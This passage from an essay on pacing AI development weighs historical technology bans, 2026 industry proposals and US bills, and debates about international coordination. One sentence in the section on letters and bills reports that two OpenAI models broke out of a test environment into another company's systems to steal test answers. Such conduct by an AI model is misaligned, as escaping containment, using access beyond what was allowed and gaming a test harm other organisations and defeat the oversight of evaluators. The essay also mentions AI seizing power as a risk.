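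The milestones could also either reduce or increase risk. A space industry could deflect asteroids or aim them at Earth, and a richer economy funds AI research as well as safety. Nielsen advises continual re-evaluation by independent judges with different views. That is sensible for a research grant, but harder to follow for a project that takes a century and makes humanity safer only when it is finished.

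### What past restraint achieved

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a treaty on superintelligence, and it failed. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take control of dangerous atomic work in every country. The authority would have had inspectors, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan delayed nothing, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

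Later controls on nuclear weapons did better, though they slowed proliferation rather than preventing it. According to IFP, the weapons have consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. Sandberg attributes this to the difficulty of obtaining materials and key components, and to political pressure more than to law.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and in nearly 60 years no country is known to have put one there. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in June 1966, and governments agreed on a text that December. Agreement was easy partly because bombs in orbit offered few advantages over missiles on the ground. Even so, the Soviet Union later built a missile whose warhead travelled through orbit but came down before completing a circuit.

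Biologists managed a shorter pause without a treaty. In July 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules, so most of the work waited about seven months. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, many depended on public money, and the scientists expected to resume the experiments. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made with the same techniques, so the pause doesn't seem to have delayed medical progress much.

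Limits on editing the human germline, or making genetic changes that children inherit, have lasted longer. Scientists first reported editing human embryos with CRISPR in 2015, and many countries forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did so anyway and announced the birth of twins in 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice has not become common. The law is only part of the reason. The procedure is also risky, many scientists consider it wrong, and most couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead.

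Katja Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI gives more examples, including human cloning, geoengineering and some kinds of nuclear power. It also includes vaccines against strep A, which American regulators barred from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. These examples show that useful technologies don't always get built, but not that societies decline the right ones. They also mix deliberate choices with overcautious rules that nobody got round to changing.

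### How far AI resembles the successes

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, have strong reasons to want it, and answer to many different authorities. Applied to these cases, his conditions look roughly like this:

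| Technology | Equipment is easy to spot | Demand is weak | Few decision-makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Nine countries had them after 80 years |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | Yes, in 1974 | Pause of about seven months |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | No confirmed births |
| Encryption software | No | No | No | American export controls of the 1990s largely failed |
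| Superintelligence | Yes, for now | No | Yes, for now | Undecided |

Superintelligence is most like nuclear weapons in this comparison. The data centres are enormous, a handful of companies lead the field, and nearly all of them depend on machines from ASML. People in the chip industry told Nielsen that ASML's position is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks it might take a competitor well over a decade. In 2018 the United States began pressing ASML to restrict sales to China, so governments have already used this dependence to try to limit who gets the machines.

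Better algorithms would gradually weaken a ban that relies on finding data centres, as they would the draft treaty's limit on chips. Such a ban is therefore much easier to enforce for five years than for fifty.

Sandberg adds that none of the bans he studied was completely effective. That was tolerable for nuclear weapons, since the world has so far survived nine countries having them, but it might not survive one hostile superintelligence. However, changing the order in which two technologies arrive only requires delaying one of them, and even an imperfect ban can do that if cheating is slow and expensive.

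### Letters, waiting periods and bills in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they didn't ask any company to slow down.

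Soon after two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him, and the prisoner's dilemma in its headline is the same problem as in the race model. The employees' letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that both companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

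In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law to achieve this, which would place outside evaluators in the companies and limit how quickly AI can improve itself. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

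The limit would be a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

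This is differential development inside one company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, explains that safety and security researchers may use a new model during the 14 days. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety work, joining dozens who had already moved.

A waiting period does little to slow AI at its present pace, but could slow it a lot in an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build and the company can't start on the next one until the wait is over. Ten generations would take five years without a wait, about five years and five months with a 14-day wait, and seven and a half years with a 90-day wait. If AI cut the building time to one month, ten generations would take ten months without a wait but more than three years with a 90-day wait. The real delay would be shorter, because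 the company could keep working with its older models during each wait.

Congress has moved more slowly than the companies. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from developers of the most advanced AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

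*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on the table by early December. A revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would become 32 times as long in those 18 months.

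None of these is law, and they have powerful opponents. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented from Amodei's September proposal and that Washington called it a hoax. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. There is some precedent for such capture. Sandberg notes that dairy companies used arguments about the public interest to lobby for Canada's ban on margarine, which lasted from 1886 to 1949.

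Some critics who want stronger rules also distrust the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company that is winning proposes it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic hopes to set an example that its rivals will follow, but also pushes them to go faster by racing to stay in front.

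An essay published in November in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay did not offer to stop AI development, but a treaty is unlikely unless the American and Chinese governments both see the danger. They have taken at least one small practical step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents that Amodei says the White House has set up with China.

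### Months of delay and decades of building

Nobody in these debates proposes waiting for a town on Mars. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in five years and the town takes a century, AI progress would have to slow to a twentieth of its present speed for the town to come first. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, using a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. A similar effort on Mars would still leave the town decades behind superintelligence.

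Raising the poorest people's incomes to $8.30 a day would take about half a century at 2 percent growth, so AI progress would have to slow to a tenth of its pace for that to happen first. Another way to change the order is Plan A, which would delay superintelligence while people used the AI they already had. In the version that Rodriguez and Cox describe, the economy grows faster during the slowdown than in any period of history, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Living standards could then rise a great deal before superintelligence, provided the income reached people who no longer earned wages.

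Cooperation does not take a fixed amount of time to achieve. The Outer Space Treaty went from first drafts to an agreed text in months, roughly as long as the delays that AI companies now discuss, although a treaty on superintelligence would require a much bigger sacrifice. Cooperation is also the only one of the three milestones that could itself create the delay needed to reach it. If the United States and China agree on a short pause, they can use it to negotiate a longer one.

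### Assadi and Ord on whether anyone decides

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers the possibility that competition will lead to a future almost nobody would have chosen, and uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although humanity had never decided to.

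Assadi thinks such an outcome could be prevented by a world government, strong coordination between countries, or defence becoming so much easier than attack that a society can safely ignore its competitors. If competition always prevents humanity from choosing when all three are missing, the chance that humanity fails to choose is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of no world government, a 60 percent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and an 80 percent chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are absent. Then the chance of failure is at least about 34 percent. To get that minimum below 1 percent, someone would have to be about 80 percent sure that each condition would hold if the earlier ones didn't, or nearly certain of one.

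This calculation leaves out futures in which humanity dies out or AI seizes power first. It also concerns the very long run, and a ten-year delay doesn't require anyone to control competition forever. Assadi accepts that deliberate choices can shape events for centuries, and points out that many countries restrict nuclear power at some cost to their economies. The farming comparison is also weak for AI because Stone Age bands had no means of making a global agreement, whereas the leaders of the United States and China can call each other.

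Toby Ord argued in July 2026 that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He expects the danger to become easier to see as AI improves, until leaders fear for their own families and no longer need abstract arguments about extinction. He also thinks racing is a poor alternative, because if the United States were close to building a machine that could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to attack before the machine was finished.

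Assadi and Ord also have different expectations about verification. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for a mock nuclear inspection that looked honest but cheated. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling bombs it had kept. Ord instead cites the United States and the Soviet Union, which cut bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway for each other's spy planes to see. He suggests that countries could destroy equal amounts of computing power in a similar way.

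Both examples are relevant because an AI treaty would need to verify that chips have been destroyed and check what working chips are calculating. Destruction is easy to see, but checking a working chip's calculations requires software or hardware that both sides trust. Destroying known chips also doesn't show whether others are hidden. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends prize competitions for verification technology and a data centre that outsiders can fully inspect. Supporters and opponents of a pause could both favour speeding up this work, which is a form of differential development.

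Ord also puts more faith in moral change than most writers on AI. Around 1900 many intellectuals assumed that once people could alter future generations, they would. Scientists can now do much of this, but nearly all of them refrain because they think it would be wrong. Ord thinks AI researchers could come to feel the same way about some kinds of work, such as making an AI's written reasoning impossible for people to follow.

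Sandberg, by contrast, thinks bans on human cloning succeeded simply because hardly anyone wanted it. If he is right, the example offers little hope for AI, which many people want. Ord would answer that moral arguments are part of why demand is low. That seems partly true of cloning, but no company ever expected to earn trillions of dollars from it. A norm among AI researchers would have to hold against much stronger temptation, and He Jiankui broke the norm against germline editing with far less to gain.

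Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause ends automatically and a moratorium ends only when society decides to lift it. He admits that a moratorium could backfire if many companies gathered just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it was lifted. But people might get used to it, and investors might stop betting on its end. There may be time to try, since Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038, and even a treaty that took ten years to negotiate could be in place before then. He also thinks such AI could conceivably come within nine months, in which case companies and governments would have only the tools they have now.
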